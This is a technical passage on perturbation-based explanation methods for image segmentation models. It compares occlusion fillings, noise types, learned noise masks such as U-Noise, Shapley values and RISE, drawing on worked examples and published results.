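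Covert and colleagues argue that averaging over the conditional distribution is the only form of removal consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Marginal sampling would give the same result if the hidden and visible pixels were independent, but neighbouring pixels are far from independent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls plain occlusion unbiased under independence and biased otherwise. However, occlusion with a constant colour can be biased even under independence, because it need not reproduce the average response.

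The choice of sampling depends on the question as well as on the argument from probability. Someone who wants to know what a segmentation model responds to may prefer marginal sampling, because a model can react strongly to a patch that was easy to predict. Conditional sampling suits someone who wants to know what information a region added, but it needs a model of how pixels depend on one another, and errors in that model affect the map.

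Both kinds of sampling multiply the number of runs. A 10-pixel filter with a stride of 1 has 215 × 215 positions on a 224 × 224 image, so drawing ten samples at each position requires about 460,000 runs. Zintgraf and colleagues needed an average of 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending on the classifier. Drawing more than ten samples made no significant difference in their experiments.

### Five fillings on radar images of floods

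In their earlier flood-mapping study, Schlegel and Hänsch tested how the filling changes an occlusion map in segmentation. They trained a U-Net to label every pixel as water or non-water, using Sen1Floods11, a set of 446 hand-labelled radar images of floods in 11 countries. Each image has two channels, VV and VH, named after the orientation of the radar waves that the satellite sends and receives.

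They moved square filters of 8, 32 and 128 pixels over the images and recorded the drop in the mean probability of water over areas that the model had originally labelled as water, leaving out the hidden pixels. They repeated this with five fillings:

- **Channel mean:** one constant for each channel, 0.84 for VV and 1.01 for VH.
- **Water statistics:** random values from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of water pixels.
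- **Surrounding statistics:** random values from a normal distribution fitted to the pixels around the filter.
- **Shuffling:** the original pixels in random order.
- **External patches:** squares from other images.

For every replacement except the channel mean, the map is an average of ten versions. The 8-pixel filter has 4,096 non-overlapping positions on a 512 × 512 image, so ten versions take 40,960 model runs.

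The results depended on what the filling resembled. The images are mostly background, so the channel mean and most external patches look more like land than water. With these fillings, the prediction got worse when the filter covered water and barely changed when it covered land. The smooth constant patch even improved the prediction slightly there. A reader of these maps would conclude that the model recognises water by looking at other water.

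Filling with water statistics reversed the pattern. Covering water had hardly any effect, because it replaced one water-like texture with another. Covering land made the prediction worse, so the land now looked important. Along the banks, the artificial water extended the real water and made the model more confident about it. Filling with surrounding statistics or shuffled pixels mainly affected the banks, where it mixed water-like and land-like values. Some positions there supported the prediction and others weakened it.

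Schlegel and Hänsch attribute the differences to how well each filling represents the original signal. This explains the places where the drop is close to zero, but it doesn't fully explain the direction of the drop elsewhere. It isn't obvious why artificial water in the middle of a field should make the model less certain about real water outside the filter. Schlegel and Hänsch suggest that a clear separation between the two classes influences the model more than closed shapes do.

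The colour scales of their published maps roughly indicate the size of the effects. The table lists the positive and negative ends of each scale. These are display limits, so the largest individual scores may differ.

| Filling | 128-pixel filter | 32-pixel filter | 8-pixel filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel mean | ±0.010 | ±0.0030 | ±0.0004 |
| Water statistics | ±0.008 | ±0.0020 | ±0.0004 |
| Surrounding statistics | ±0.030 | ±0.0030 | ±0.0001 |
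| Shuffling | ±0.015 | ±0.0015 | ±0.0001 |
| External patches | ±0.010 | ±0.0030 | ±0.0003 |

Even the widest scale covers a change of only three percentage points in the probability of water. The order of the fillings also changes with filter size. Filling with the surrounding statistics gives the widest scale at 128 pixels but ties for the narrowest at 8 pixels. This is probably because the pixels around a small square usually resemble the ones inside it, while those around a large square may show something else. Filter size and filling therefore cannot be judged separately.

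The scores may be small partly because the program cuts each 512 × 512 image into four tiles of 256 × 256 pixels, predicts them separately and joins the results. A filter in one tile therefore cannot affect the other three. If a lake covers equal areas of all four tiles, and hiding a patch lowers the probability of water by 0.04 within its own tile, the average drop over the whole lake is 0.01. Even neighbouring pixels cannot influence each other across a tile border, so a zero there doesn't show how the network uses context. A 128-pixel filter hides only 6% of the full image, but a quarter of the area the network processes at once.

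The study covers only one network and one task, and Schlegel and Hänsch compared the maps by eye, without statistics over the whole test set. They also don't report how much the ten random versions differed, which would matter most for the 8-pixel filter, where the scores are tiny. But a single clear reversal is enough to show that the filling can change the conclusion drawn from an occlusion map. As they note, the method doesn't show whether a prediction changed because the original values were missing or because new information replaced them.

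One check that takes little computation is to save the difference between the filling and the original pixels at every position and display it next to the occlusion map. Where the difference is close to zero, the filling has barely changed the image, so a low score there should not count as evidence that the region is unimportant. It also helps to use two fillings that resemble different classes, such as land and water.

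### Generated fillings

An inpainter is a model that fills a gap in an image with content that matches the rest. Unlike a grey square, the filled region has no artificial edges, and it looks more like the images the segmentation model was trained on. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) lists medical uses such as removing tumours and replacing lesions with realistic healthy tissue.

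*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) compared six fillings for classifiers. Three were the average colour, a blur and random colours. The other three, a simple local average and two trained inpainters, used the visible pixels. The researchers removed random pixels from 1,000 photographs, assuming that scattered gaps should not destroy the evidence for the class. The classifier gave the correct class a higher probability when either inpainter filled the gaps than with any of the other four fillings.

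In this test, a filling scores well if the class stays recognisable, whereas in the bird experiment it scored well if the class became unrecognisable. These criteria are compatible because a good filling should preserve the prediction when the hidden pixels are redundant, but should not bring the object back when all of it is hidden. Random noise did best in the bird experiment, but random colours did poorly when Chang and colleagues removed scattered pixels, because noise destroys evidence whether or not the missing pixels mattered.

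Agarwal and Nguyen used an inpainter to fill the pixels hidden by the sliding filter. In one photograph of a freight car, a grey square of 29 × 29 pixels over part of the car lowered the class probability from 0.832 to 0.391. The inpainter completed the car instead, and in such cases the probability often fell less. Across 1,000 photographs, a 53-pixel square placed outside the box around the object changed the probability by an average of 0.09 when filled with grey and 0.04 when filled with generated content. At least part of the apparent importance of the surroundings therefore came from the grey square, although the inpainter may also have restored some real context.

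Maps made with generated fillings did better on several tests, but often by small margins. On a deletion test, where lower is better, maps made with grey squares scored 0.200 on ImageNet, those made with generated fillings 0.177 and random maps 0.208. On Places365, a collection of scenes, the figures were 0.256, 0.194 and 0.215, so the grey-square maps did worse than random ones. The error in locating objects fell from 41.9% to 38.95%. Treating the whole image as the object gives an error of 39.7% in the paper's table but 38.56% in the table's caption, so the improved maps may not have beaten even that baseline. A map also scores worse on this localisation test if it marks context, which an explanation of a segmentation often should reveal.

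Maps made with different filter sizes, from 5 to 53 pixels, were more alike with generated fillings on two of three measures of similarity. That is a practical advantage, but generating the fillings is slow. The inpainter took 0.2 seconds per 512 × 512 image, so the fillings alone would take about 15 minutes for the 4,356 positions of the standard filter.

The greater drawback is that a realistic filling may restore the evidence the experiment was meant to remove. If a filter covers one wheel of a car, the inpainter can draw a new one based on the surrounding bodywork. The segmentation model then labels the car as before, and the map shows no drop, although the model may rely heavily on wheels. Popescu and colleagues describe a trade-off in which crude fillings produce false positives, regions that look important only because the filling is strange. Generated fillings reduce these but can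 produce false negatives, because the new content is so similar to the old.

They propose filling the gap with knockoffs, a tool from statistics. A knockoff is an artificial variable that has the same statistical relationships to the other variables as the original but carries no additional information about the label. Subject to these conditions, it should differ from the original as much as possible. For images, this means content that looks natural without being a copy. Popescu and colleagues generated such fillings with a small neural network and used them to explain a classifier on 2,966 correctly labelled digits. One version of the network fitted the training data too closely and gave a worse balance between looking natural and differing from the original. Photographs vary far more than digits, so the approach still needs to be shown to work on them.

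Inpainters also have limits. Agarwal and Nguyen's inpainter convincingly filled the area behind a removed bird, but when it had to fill the background around a visible bird, it added feathers and beaks. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to turn an image into the classifier's second choice of class. It fills at most 50% of the image, because beyond that the generator often adds another object instead. It also restricts the test to classes that the generator can depict. The underlying problem, which Chang and colleagues acknowledge, is that an explanation can only be as good as the generator's model of what could fill the gap.

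### Removing whole objects from a street

Covering an entire object makes it harder for an inpainter to restore. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) covered whole objects in this way with the segmentation network UperNet on ADE20k, a collection of scenes with 140 annotated classes. They slightly widened an object's human-drawn mask and let an inpainter fill the area. The inpainter worked poorly on large objects, so they removed only objects that covered less than 30% of the image, and no background classes such as road or sky.

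Shetty and colleagues then checked whether the IoU of the other classes with the ground truth had changed by more than a set threshold. Removing cars changed the result for road in 21% of cases and for sidewalk in 22%. In some examples, the network labelled parts of the road as sidewalk once the car was gone. Removing a plant changed the result for the pot in 50% of cases, often because the network labelled the empty pot as a trash can, which they consider a harmless dependence. The percentages measure how often the prediction depended on the removed object, whether removing it made the prediction better or worse.

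They argue that the inpainter's flaws did not cause these effects, because flaws should have disturbed the segmentation after every removal, and only particular pairs of classes reacted. This makes a general disturbance unlikely, but the flaws could still have affected specific classes. An inpainter that replaces a car will usually draw road or sidewalk, and slightly wrong asphalt could affect just those two classes.

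Unedited photographs provide a better check because no inpainter is involved. In 258 images with cars, the network reached an IoU of 0.86 for road and 0.67 for sidewalk. In 149 images without cars, it reached only 0.68 and 0.40. This supports the conclusion that the network uses cars to tell road from sidewalk. However, streets without cars may be harder to segment for other reasons, such as unpaved surfaces or unusual views.

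Shetty and colleagues then trained the network on images with objects removed. After this training, removing cars affected road in 9% of cases and sidewalk in 14%. The IoU on real photographs without cars also rose, to 0.72 for road and 0.46 for sidewalk. Some of the first improvement could come from the network getting used to the inpainter's output, but that cannot easily explain the gain on real photographs. Most of the gap between images with and without cars remained, so either the training only partly removed the dependence on cars or much of the gap had other causes.

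## Injected noise and learned noise masks

Noise degrades the original pixels by an adjustable amount instead of replacing them, as a filling does. The program adds a different random number $n_i$ to each pixel $i$ under the filter, runs the model and records the drop in score as before. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, random numbers with a standard deviation of 5 make a wheel slightly grainy, while a standard deviation of 50 hides its spokes.

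Noise damages fine detail most, because random numbers largely cancel out over an area. With a standard deviation of 50, noise in a 30 × 30 filter typically shifts the average brightness by only 1.7. The noise can therefore destroy the wheel's texture while leaving its outline and overall darkness visible.

Some procedures with similar names work differently. The flood-mapping study replaced the radar pixels with random values, and Gipiškis's "Gaussian" filter is a blur. *SmoothGrad* (2017) makes gradient maps less grainy by averaging them over many noisy copies of an image, but it doesn't measure the change in score. For this averaging, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) recommends about 50 copies and noise with a standard deviation of 5–20% of the pixel range.

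### Gaussian, uniform, salt-and-pepper and speckle noise

The table shows how four common types of noise change a pixel of brightness $v$, where $\varepsilon$ is a random number from the standard normal distribution.

| Noise | New value | Character |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | $v + \sigma\varepsilon$ | Many small changes, a few large ones |
| Uniform | $v$ plus a number between $-a$ and $a$ | No change larger than $a$ |
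| Salt-and-pepper | 0 or 255 with probability $q$, otherwise $v$ | Destroys some pixels and leaves the rest intact |
| Multiplicative (speckle) | $v(1 + \sigma\varepsilon)$ | Changes bright pixels more than dark ones |

Gaussian and uniform noise have the same standard deviation if $a = \sqrt{3}\,\sigma$, and at low levels their effects are nearly the same. Salt-and-pepper noise also shifts the average brightness. If it affects 10% of the pixels, the average of a patch with a brightness of 180 falls to about 175, and that of a patch with a brightness of 40 rises to about 49, so the drop in score partly reflects lower contrast.

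Speckle occurs naturally in radar and ultrasound images, so it is a realistic disturbance for them. With $\sigma = 0.1$, it typically changes a pixel of brightness 200 by 20 and a pixel of brightness 20 by 2. Black pixels never change. On an ordinary photograph, a map made with speckle would therefore tend to understate the importance of dark regions such as tyres and shadows.

Programs often clip noisy values to the permitted range, which can change the experiment. For example, if Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20 is added to a black pixel, clipping the negative values raises the pixel's brightness by 8 on average. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) contains an extreme case from image classification. Its program adds weak Gaussian noise under a 5 × 5 filter to normalised images, in which zero is the average colour, and then clips the result to between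 0 and 1. This turns every darker-than-average pixel into the average colour. The paper acknowledges that the clipping has more effect than the noise and that the perturbation amounts to partial occlusion.

### Independent and spatially correlated noise

Noise can vary independently from pixel to pixel, or neighbouring pixels can shift together. Suppose the score changes by $g_i$ for each unit of brightness at pixel $i$. For small noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the change in score is

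$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2} \quad \text{(independent)}, \qquad \sigma\left|\sum_i g_i\right| \quad \text{(all pixels shift together)}$$

For a 10 × 10 filter with $\sigma = 20$ and $g_i = 0.00001$ at every pixel, independent noise changes the score by about 0.002 and a common shift changes it by about 0.02. But if the model responds to an edge, half the $g_i$ may be positive and half negative. Independent noise then still changes the score by about 0.002, but a common shift has no effect because it leaves the edge's contrast unchanged.

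Independent noise is therefore better for testing texture and edges, and correlated noise for testing shading and larger shapes. Blurring independent noise and then restoring its standard deviation produces noise with a grain size between the two. Grain size is then another setting that a paper should report, along with the filter size.

### What the average change measures

For small noise and a smooth score, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

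$$S(x+n) \approx S(x) + \sum_i g_i n_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} h_{ij} n_i n_j$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient at pixel $i$ and the second derivatives $h_{ij}$ describe the curvature of the score. If the noise has a mean of zero, the gradient term disappears from the average. If it is also independent between pixels, the products $n_i n_j$ average to zero except when $i = j$, where they average to $\sigma^2$. With $D = S(x) - S(x+n)$, as for any other occlusion, the results are

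$$\mathbb{E}[D] \approx -\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i h_{ii}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D^2] \approx \sigma^2\sum_i g_i^2$$

The second formula leaves out smaller terms that contain the curvature. If the score is locally linear, the average drop is zero however much the region matters, because the noise draws that raise the score cancel those that lower it. The mean change reflects curvature, and the spread of the changes reflects the size of the gradient.

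The two can rank regions in opposite order. In an invented example with a 10 × 10 filter and $\sigma = 20$, the wing of an airplane has a gradient of 0.00001 at every pixel and no curvature. The tail has no gradient but has a second derivative of $-2.5 \times 10^{-8}$ at every pixel, so any small change in its brightness lowers the score.

| Region | Mean drop | Root of the mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
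| Wing | 0 | 0.002 |
| Tail | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

A map of mean changes shows only the tail, while in a map of root mean squared changes the wing is four times as bright as the tail. If the wing has a brightness of 180 and the score stays linear, filling the wing with black would lower the score by 0.18. Replacing the black filling with noise but still mapping the average drop would therefore hide the wing.

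Noise with only positive values avoids the cancellation because it also brightens the region. If the noise averages 20 units, it raises the score at the wing by 0.02, and the equivalent negative noise lowers the score by the same amount. A classification method in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) uses positive-only perturbations to find where the model is sensitive to an added white line, and negative-only ones to find where removing a line matters. The two explanations are opposed, so the method subtracts one from the other.

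Curvature in real networks has several sources. Many networks use ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, so their logits are piecewise linear. Noise changes the average logit only when some draws cross from one linear piece to another. The softmax adds further curvature. With two classes, noise in the logits tends to pull the average probability toward 0.5, so a map of mean probability changes may partly show where the model was confident.

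The expansion does not apply to the Dice score, which changes in jumps when pixel labels flip. When Dice is measured against the original prediction, lost and gained pixels both lower it, so their effects cannot cancel. However, noise too weak to flip any label does not lower the score.

The approximation also stops holding when the noise is strong. In *Uncertainty evaluation of segmentation models for Earth observation* (2025), noise confined to individual objects in satellite images of farmland lowered one model's mean IoU from 64.8 to 59.8 at a noise level of 0.25. The experiments also varied the noise during training. Training noise matters for explanations because a model that has learned to tolerate noise may barely react to it, even in a region the model needs.

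### How many draws a position needs

Each draw of the noise gives a different drop, so the program has to average several. If the drops have a standard deviation of $s$, the standard error of their average over $n$ draws is $s/\sqrt{n}$. Suppose the cockpit combines the wing's gradient with the tail's curvature. Its average drop is 0.0005 and the spread is about 0.002 per draw. To bring the standard error down to 0.00025, half the size of the effect, the program needs

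$$n = \left(\frac{0.002}{0.00025}\right)^2 = 64$$

draws. A 320 × 320 image has 1,024 positions for this filter without overlap, so the map takes 65,536 runs, or about 55 minutes at 50 milliseconds each. A constant colour would need 1,024 runs and take 51 seconds. Even after 64 draws, the map would contain false spots. If none of the 1,024 positions had any average effect, about 47 of them would still appear to differ from zero by more than two standard errors.

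The spread itself takes far fewer draws to estimate. The typical error is about 24% with 10 draws and about 9% with 64. A map of squared changes therefore takes less computation and is also more sensitive to the gradient.

Stronger noise also reduces the number of draws needed. Doubling $\sigma$ quadruples the mean drop but only doubles the spread, so 16 draws give the same relative precision as 64, provided the expansion still holds. Each noise pattern can also be used twice, once added and once subtracted, so that the gradient's contribution cancels within each pair. If the pixels in the cockpit do not interact, a single pair has a standard error of about 0.00007, smaller than that of 64 independent draws. In a real network, interactions between pixels would make the pairs less precise.

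### U-Noise: a second network that places the noise

*U-Noise* (Koker, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2021) replaces the moving filter with a neural network that sets how much noise each pixel receives. The reasoning is that a pixel cannot matter much if adding strong noise to it barely affects the model's output. The method builds partly on Cloak, a privacy method that learns one fixed noise pattern to obscure parts of images, but U-Noise adapts the pattern to each image.

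The method uses two networks. The utility model $U$ is the segmentation model under investigation, and its weights stay frozen. The interpretability model $N$ is a smaller U-Net that returns a value $B_i$ between 0 and 1 for every pixel. In each training step, the program

1. runs $N$ on a training image to obtain $B$;
2. scales $B$ to a chosen range of standard deviations, from $\sigma_{\min}$ to $\sigma_{\max}$;
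3. multiplies these by random numbers and adds the result to the image;
4. runs $U$ on the noisy image;
5. computes the loss and adjusts the weights of $N$.

The noisy pixel should be

$$x'_i = x_i + \left[\sigma_{\min} + B_i(\sigma_{\max} - \sigma_{\min})\right]\varepsilon_i$$

The published equation places $\sigma_{\min}$ outside the random term, which would brighten every pixel by the same amount. That contradicts the accompanying description and is probably a misprint. The loss is

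$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CrossEntropy}(y, \hat{y}) - \lambda \log B$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the prediction for the noisy image and $y$ the annotated mask. Cross-entropy is low when the model gives the correct classes high probabilities, so it pushes $N$ to protect the pixels $U$ needs. The second term rewards noise everywhere. It falls by the same amount when $B_i$ rises from 0.1 to 0.2 as when it rises from 0.5 to 1, so the incentive is strongest at pixels that are almost clean. The setting $\lambda$ balances the two terms, which means that the values of $B$ show relative importance and have no natural zero.

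The cancellation in the average score does not affect this loss in the same way. For one output pixel with two classes and logits that respond linearly to the input, small noise of equal strength raises the average cross-entropy by about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,p(1-p)\sum_i g_i^2$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct class and $g_i$ is now the gradient of the difference between the logits. The squares prevent positive and negative gradients from cancelling. But $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and only 0.02 at 0.98, so the same noise costs about 13 times as much where the model is undecided. $N$ therefore has more reason to protect evidence for uncertain pixels, such as those on an organ's border, than evidence for confident ones.

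Because the loss uses the annotation as $y$ instead of the model's original prediction, $N$ learns which pixels $U$ needs to segment the image correctly. A region that causes one of the model's mistakes may therefore receive a lot of noise and look unimportant in the map.

### Results on pancreas scans

Koker and colleagues tested the method on CT scans of the pancreas from the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a public collection of annotated scans. The utility model was a U-Net with 34 million parameters. They trained interpretability models with about 10,000, 130,000 and 537,000 parameters for 100 epochs (passes through the training data).

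Koker and colleagues compared the largest U-Noise model with Grad-CAM and with a sliding filter. The filter was 15 × 15 pixels, moved in strides of 2, and was scored by Dice against the original prediction. In the example images, U-Noise gave the pancreas the highest importance, followed by the borders of nearby organs and the outer edge of the body. Koker and colleagues suggest that the segmentation model uses these borders to locate the pancreas. They found the heatmaps from Grad-CAM and the sliding filter hard to interpret.

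A map that is easier to read is not necessarily more accurate. $N$ is a U-Net trained with pancreas masks, so it could highlight the pancreas because it has learned to segment the organ. Some versions were pretrained on pancreas segmentation before they learned to place noise. The highlighted borders are more informative, but the comparison includes no planted cue to test whether $U$ depends on them.

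The researchers set the pixels with the highest values of $B$ to zero and measured the Dice coefficient. It hardly fell while at least 90% of the image remained visible, then declined steadily. They conclude that the model needs context from many pixels. However, $N$ had learned where $U$ tolerates noise rather than zeros, and some of the decline may come from the artificial shapes and edges that zeroing creates.

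With half the image visible, networks pretrained to segment the pancreas did better, although the differences in Dice were small. The smallest network benefited least. Without pretraining, larger networks did worse, and Koker and colleagues suspect that these networks struggled to learn to find the pancreas and rank the pixels at the same time.

The difference in speed is much clearer:

| Method | Time per image | Training time |
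|---|---|---|
| U-Noise, largest network | 0.0031 seconds | 4 hours 56 minutes |
| Grad-CAM | 0.046 seconds | None |
| Sliding filter | 201 seconds | None |

Once trained, U-Noise is about 65,000 times faster than the sliding filter. Including the training, it saves time from the 89th image onwards. But this comparison uses a stride of 2, which requires many runs for a 15-pixel filter. With a stride of 15, the filter would need about one fifty-sixth of the runs, or 3.6 seconds per image, and U-Noise would save time only after about 5,000 images. Neither image count includes preparatory training or the search for a good $\lambda$.

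### Trusting the second network

U-Noise is fast because $N$ predicts from the scan where $U$ would tolerate noise, without running the segmentation model $U$ on the new image. Its map therefore cannot reflect an unusual error that $U$ makes on that scan. An ordinary occlusion map takes much longer to compute, but every value in it comes from running the model on that image.

This weakness is easy to check for individual images by adding the noise given by $N$, running $U$ ten or twenty times and comparing the masks with the original prediction. If they differ, the map has marked as unimportant something the model needed. If they agree, the protected pixels were enough, but other sets of pixels might have been enough too. A useful control is to shuffle the values of $B$ across the image. If the model tolerates the shuffled noise equally well, the test does not support the map.

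$N$ may also depend on its random initial weights. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) used small networks to generate masks that explain a classifier, and different initial weights sometimes led to plausible masks that did not overlap. Training $N$ several times would show whether the same happens in segmentation, but would multiply the five-hour training time. Anyone who updates the segmentation model also has to train $N$ again.

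### Grading other maps with learned noise

Few papers have developed U-Noise further for segmentation. Brioso and colleagues cite a 2023 version by Okamoto and colleagues that makes the maps spatially smoother. In *Trainable Noise Model as an XAI evaluation method*, Shreim, Gizzini and Ghandour (2023) used a trained U-Noise network, $N$, to grade maps from other methods. They multiplied an image by a heatmap, which darkened the areas the heatmap marked as unimportant, and gave the result to $N$. A good heatmap should keep the pixels to which $N$ assigns little noise, so less noise means a better grade. They measured the noise by the average of $N$'s output and the average of its square.

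On street scenes from Cityscapes, with road as the target class, Seg-Grad-CAM++, a variant of Seg-Grad-CAM, received less noise than the original. On satellite images of buildings, Seg-Grad-CAM++ again came first, followed by Seg-Sobol, a perturbation method adapted to segmentation, and then Seg-Grad-CAM. But applying a threshold of 0.1 to the noise mask moved Seg-Grad-CAM from last place to first.

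A ranking that reverses with such a small change in a setting is weak evidence for any of the three methods. The design also has a deeper problem: $N$ was trained on ordinary images, so its output for an image with large dark areas may be arbitrary. If it treats those areas as unimportant, it should fill them with noise, which would penalise a heatmap for being selective. Shreim and colleagues object to one of their other ways of combining image and heatmap because it produces unfamiliar inputs, but the same objection applies to simple multiplication.

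Two of the three researchers later proposed tests that run the segmentation model itself. In *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI in Semantic Segmentation*, Hammoud, Gizzini and Ghandour (2026) mask either the highlighted pixels or everything else and count how many building pixels the model still finds. When they kept only the pixels highlighted by Score-CAM, the best of six methods in this test, the model found 75% of the building pixels. It also labelled 46% of the background as building, compared with 1.4% in the untouched images. Testing the real model avoids relying on $N$, but masking this much of the image introduces other errors.

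### Learned masks without a separate noise model

One can also optimise a mask for each image without training a second network. Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean (2024), in *MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation*, start with only the predicted object visible and everything else set to zero. They enlarge the visible area until the model's new segmentation has a Dice score above 0.9 with the original prediction, then use gradients to remove whatever the prediction does not depend on. Every step uses the segmentation model, so the result applies to that particular image. However, the removed pixels are set to zero, which brings back the problems of filling with a constant value.

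*Keep the Core* (2025) reverses the goal of U-Noise. For each brain scan, its algorithm looks for a small area and a limited change in pixel values that together cause the largest segmentation error in a frozen model. Because the change is chosen rather than random, positive and negative effects cannot cancel. In the airplane wing example, shifting each of the 100 pixels by 20 units in its most harmful direction would change the score by 0.02, ten times the typical effect of random noise. The resulting map shows where the model is most vulnerable, but a pattern designed to cause errors may have little to do with the evidence the model normally uses.

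Learned masks and noise come together again in image classification. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, trained a U-Net to produce a mask $M$ and blended the image with noise:

$$x' = M \odot x + (1-M) \odot n$$

$\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel, and $n$ is Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the image. Noise replaces the image completely where $M$ is 0 and leaves it intact where $M$ is 1. The noise matches the image's brightness and contrast, but its values are independent from pixel to pixel, so it looks like television static.

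Unlike Koker and colleagues, they trained the classifier together with the mask network. The classifier had to recognise both full and masked images, while further terms in the loss kept the masks smooth and pushed most of their values towards 0 or 1. On ImageNet, the jointly trained classifier reached an accuracy of 69.8% on full images and 68.0% on masked ones, compared with 70.2% for an ordinary classifier. Accuracy fell more on CIFAR-100, a set of very small photographs, from 75.5% for the ordinary classifier to 67.0% with masking.

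On 500 ImageNet photographs, the masks did slightly better than sliding-filter maps of the same classifier. The area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, was 16.0% for the masks and 18.7% for the filter. The area under the insertion curve, where higher is better, was 57.5% for the masks and 57.2% for the filter. But the filter's maps ranked the most important pixels better, since their curves were steeper over roughly the first 20% of pixels. The test replaced deleted pixels with the same kind of noise as in training, which may have favoured the masks.

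Formby and colleagues argue that the visible regions must be sufficient for the prediction, because the classifier receives nothing else. But the mask network receives the whole image and could pass information to the classifier through the shape of the mask. A bird-shaped opening in the noise, for example, can indicate a bird regardless of what is visible inside it. This leak would be more serious in segmentation, because the mask's outline could reveal the boundary that the model is supposed to find.

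## Regions hidden together

A sliding filter hides one region at a time, so each value in the occlusion map shows the effect of hiding one region alone. The map can mislead, even with a perfect filling, if the model has the same evidence in two places or needs two pieces of evidence at once.

### The wheels and windows of a bus

Suppose a segmentation model recognises a bus by its wheels and windows, and the score is the share of the painted bodywork that keeps the label "bus". The score is 1 with everything visible and 0 with the wheels and windows both hidden. The table gives the drop in score for three models that use these two regions differently.

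| Model | Wheels hidden | Windows hidden | Both hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either region is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The model needs both regions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each region contributes half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If either region alone is enough for the model to predict the label, the occlusion map is blank over both, although the label depends entirely on them. If the model needs both regions, each gets a value of 1, and the values add up to twice the whole effect. Reading them as shares of the prediction would count the same loss twice.

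Hiding the pair and subtracting the single drops reveals the joint effect:

$$I = D_{\text{both}} - D_{\text{wheels}} - D_{\text{windows}}$$

It is 1 when either region is enough, −1 when the model needs both, and 0 when their contributions simply add up.

A 30-pixel filter has 294 positions on a 640 × 427 photograph, so testing every pair takes 43,071 runs, or 36 minutes at 50 milliseconds per run. Testing only the brightest regions of the occlusion map would be faster, but it would miss the wheels and windows when either is enough by itself, because both are dark in that map. Even testing every pair can miss regions that matter. If a destination sign on the bus were also enough by itself, hiding any two of the three regions would change nothing. Testing every group of three positions would take more than two days.

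### Shapley values share the credit

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that several explanation methods share a common form and proposed Shapley values as the standard for all of them. For an image, one starts with every region hidden and reveals them one by one in random order. Each region gets credit for the change in score when it appears, and its Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders:

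$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(m-|T|-1)!}{m!}\left[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\right]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $m$ regions, and $v(T)$ is the score when only the regions in $T$ are visible.

The wheels and windows of the bus can appear in two orders. If either region is enough for the model, the wheels raise the score by 1 when they appear first and by 0 when they appear second. If the model needs both, the two values are swapped. Each region's average is therefore one half in both cases.

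The two values add up to the whole effect, so the map neither leaves out the wheels nor counts them twice. But each value is also one half when the contributions add up, so all three models get the same values. Telling the models apart requires comparing the drop when both wheels are hidden with the drops when each is hidden alone.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values meet all three of the following conditions. The values must add up to the score with everything visible minus the baseline score. A missing input must get a value of zero. If a change to the model makes a region contribute at least as much as before in every combination of regions, that region's value must not fall. These are reasonable rules for sharing credit, but they don't require the result to show how regions interact.

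Sharing credit also makes heavily duplicated evidence look unimportant. If a bus has ten windows and any one of them is enough for the model to recognize it, each window gets a value of 0.1. Treated as a single region, the windows would get 1. A low Shapley value may therefore mean that a region matters little or that many others can replace it.

An exact calculation needs the score for every combination of visible and hidden regions. Nine regions have 512 combinations, but 294 regions have more than $10^{88}$, so in practice programs have to score only a sample of them.

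### RISE and its random masks

RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, developed for image classifiers, hides about half of the image at random in every run. The program

1. draws a 7 × 7 grid in which each cell is visible with a probability of one half;
2. enlarges the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image and crops it at a random offset, which gives a mask $m_k$ with soft edges and values between 0 and 1;
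3. multiplies the image by the mask, so that hidden areas turn black or nearly black;
4. runs the model and records the score.

After $N$ masks, the map value at pixel $u$ is

$$M(u) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[m(u)]}\sum_{k=1}^{N} S(x \odot m_k)\, m_k(u)$$

where $\mathbb{E}[m(u)]$ is the pixel's average visibility, here about 0.5. The formula estimates the average score of the runs in which the pixel was visible.

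In the bus example, RISE finds the evidence that the sliding filter misses. Suppose each mask shows the wheels and windows independently, each with a probability of one half. If the model needs only one of them, the average score is 1 for the wheels and 0.75 for a region with no influence, such as the sky. If the model needs both, the averages are 0.5 and 0.25. The wheels score 0.25 higher than the sky in both cases, so the two maps would look the same after min-max scaling. RISE therefore also fails to show whether the model needs both regions or just one of them.

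Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with a 64-pixel filter that moved in strides of 8 pixels over ImageNet photographs. For the classifier ResNet50, the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, was 0.108 for RISE and 0.142 for the filter. The area under the insertion curve, where higher is better, was 0.727 for RISE and 0.662 for the filter. RISE also did better on VGG16. But RISE used 8,000 runs per image for ResNet50, while the filter has only 441 positions on a 224 × 224 image. Some RISE maps were still noisy, especially for objects of varying sizes.

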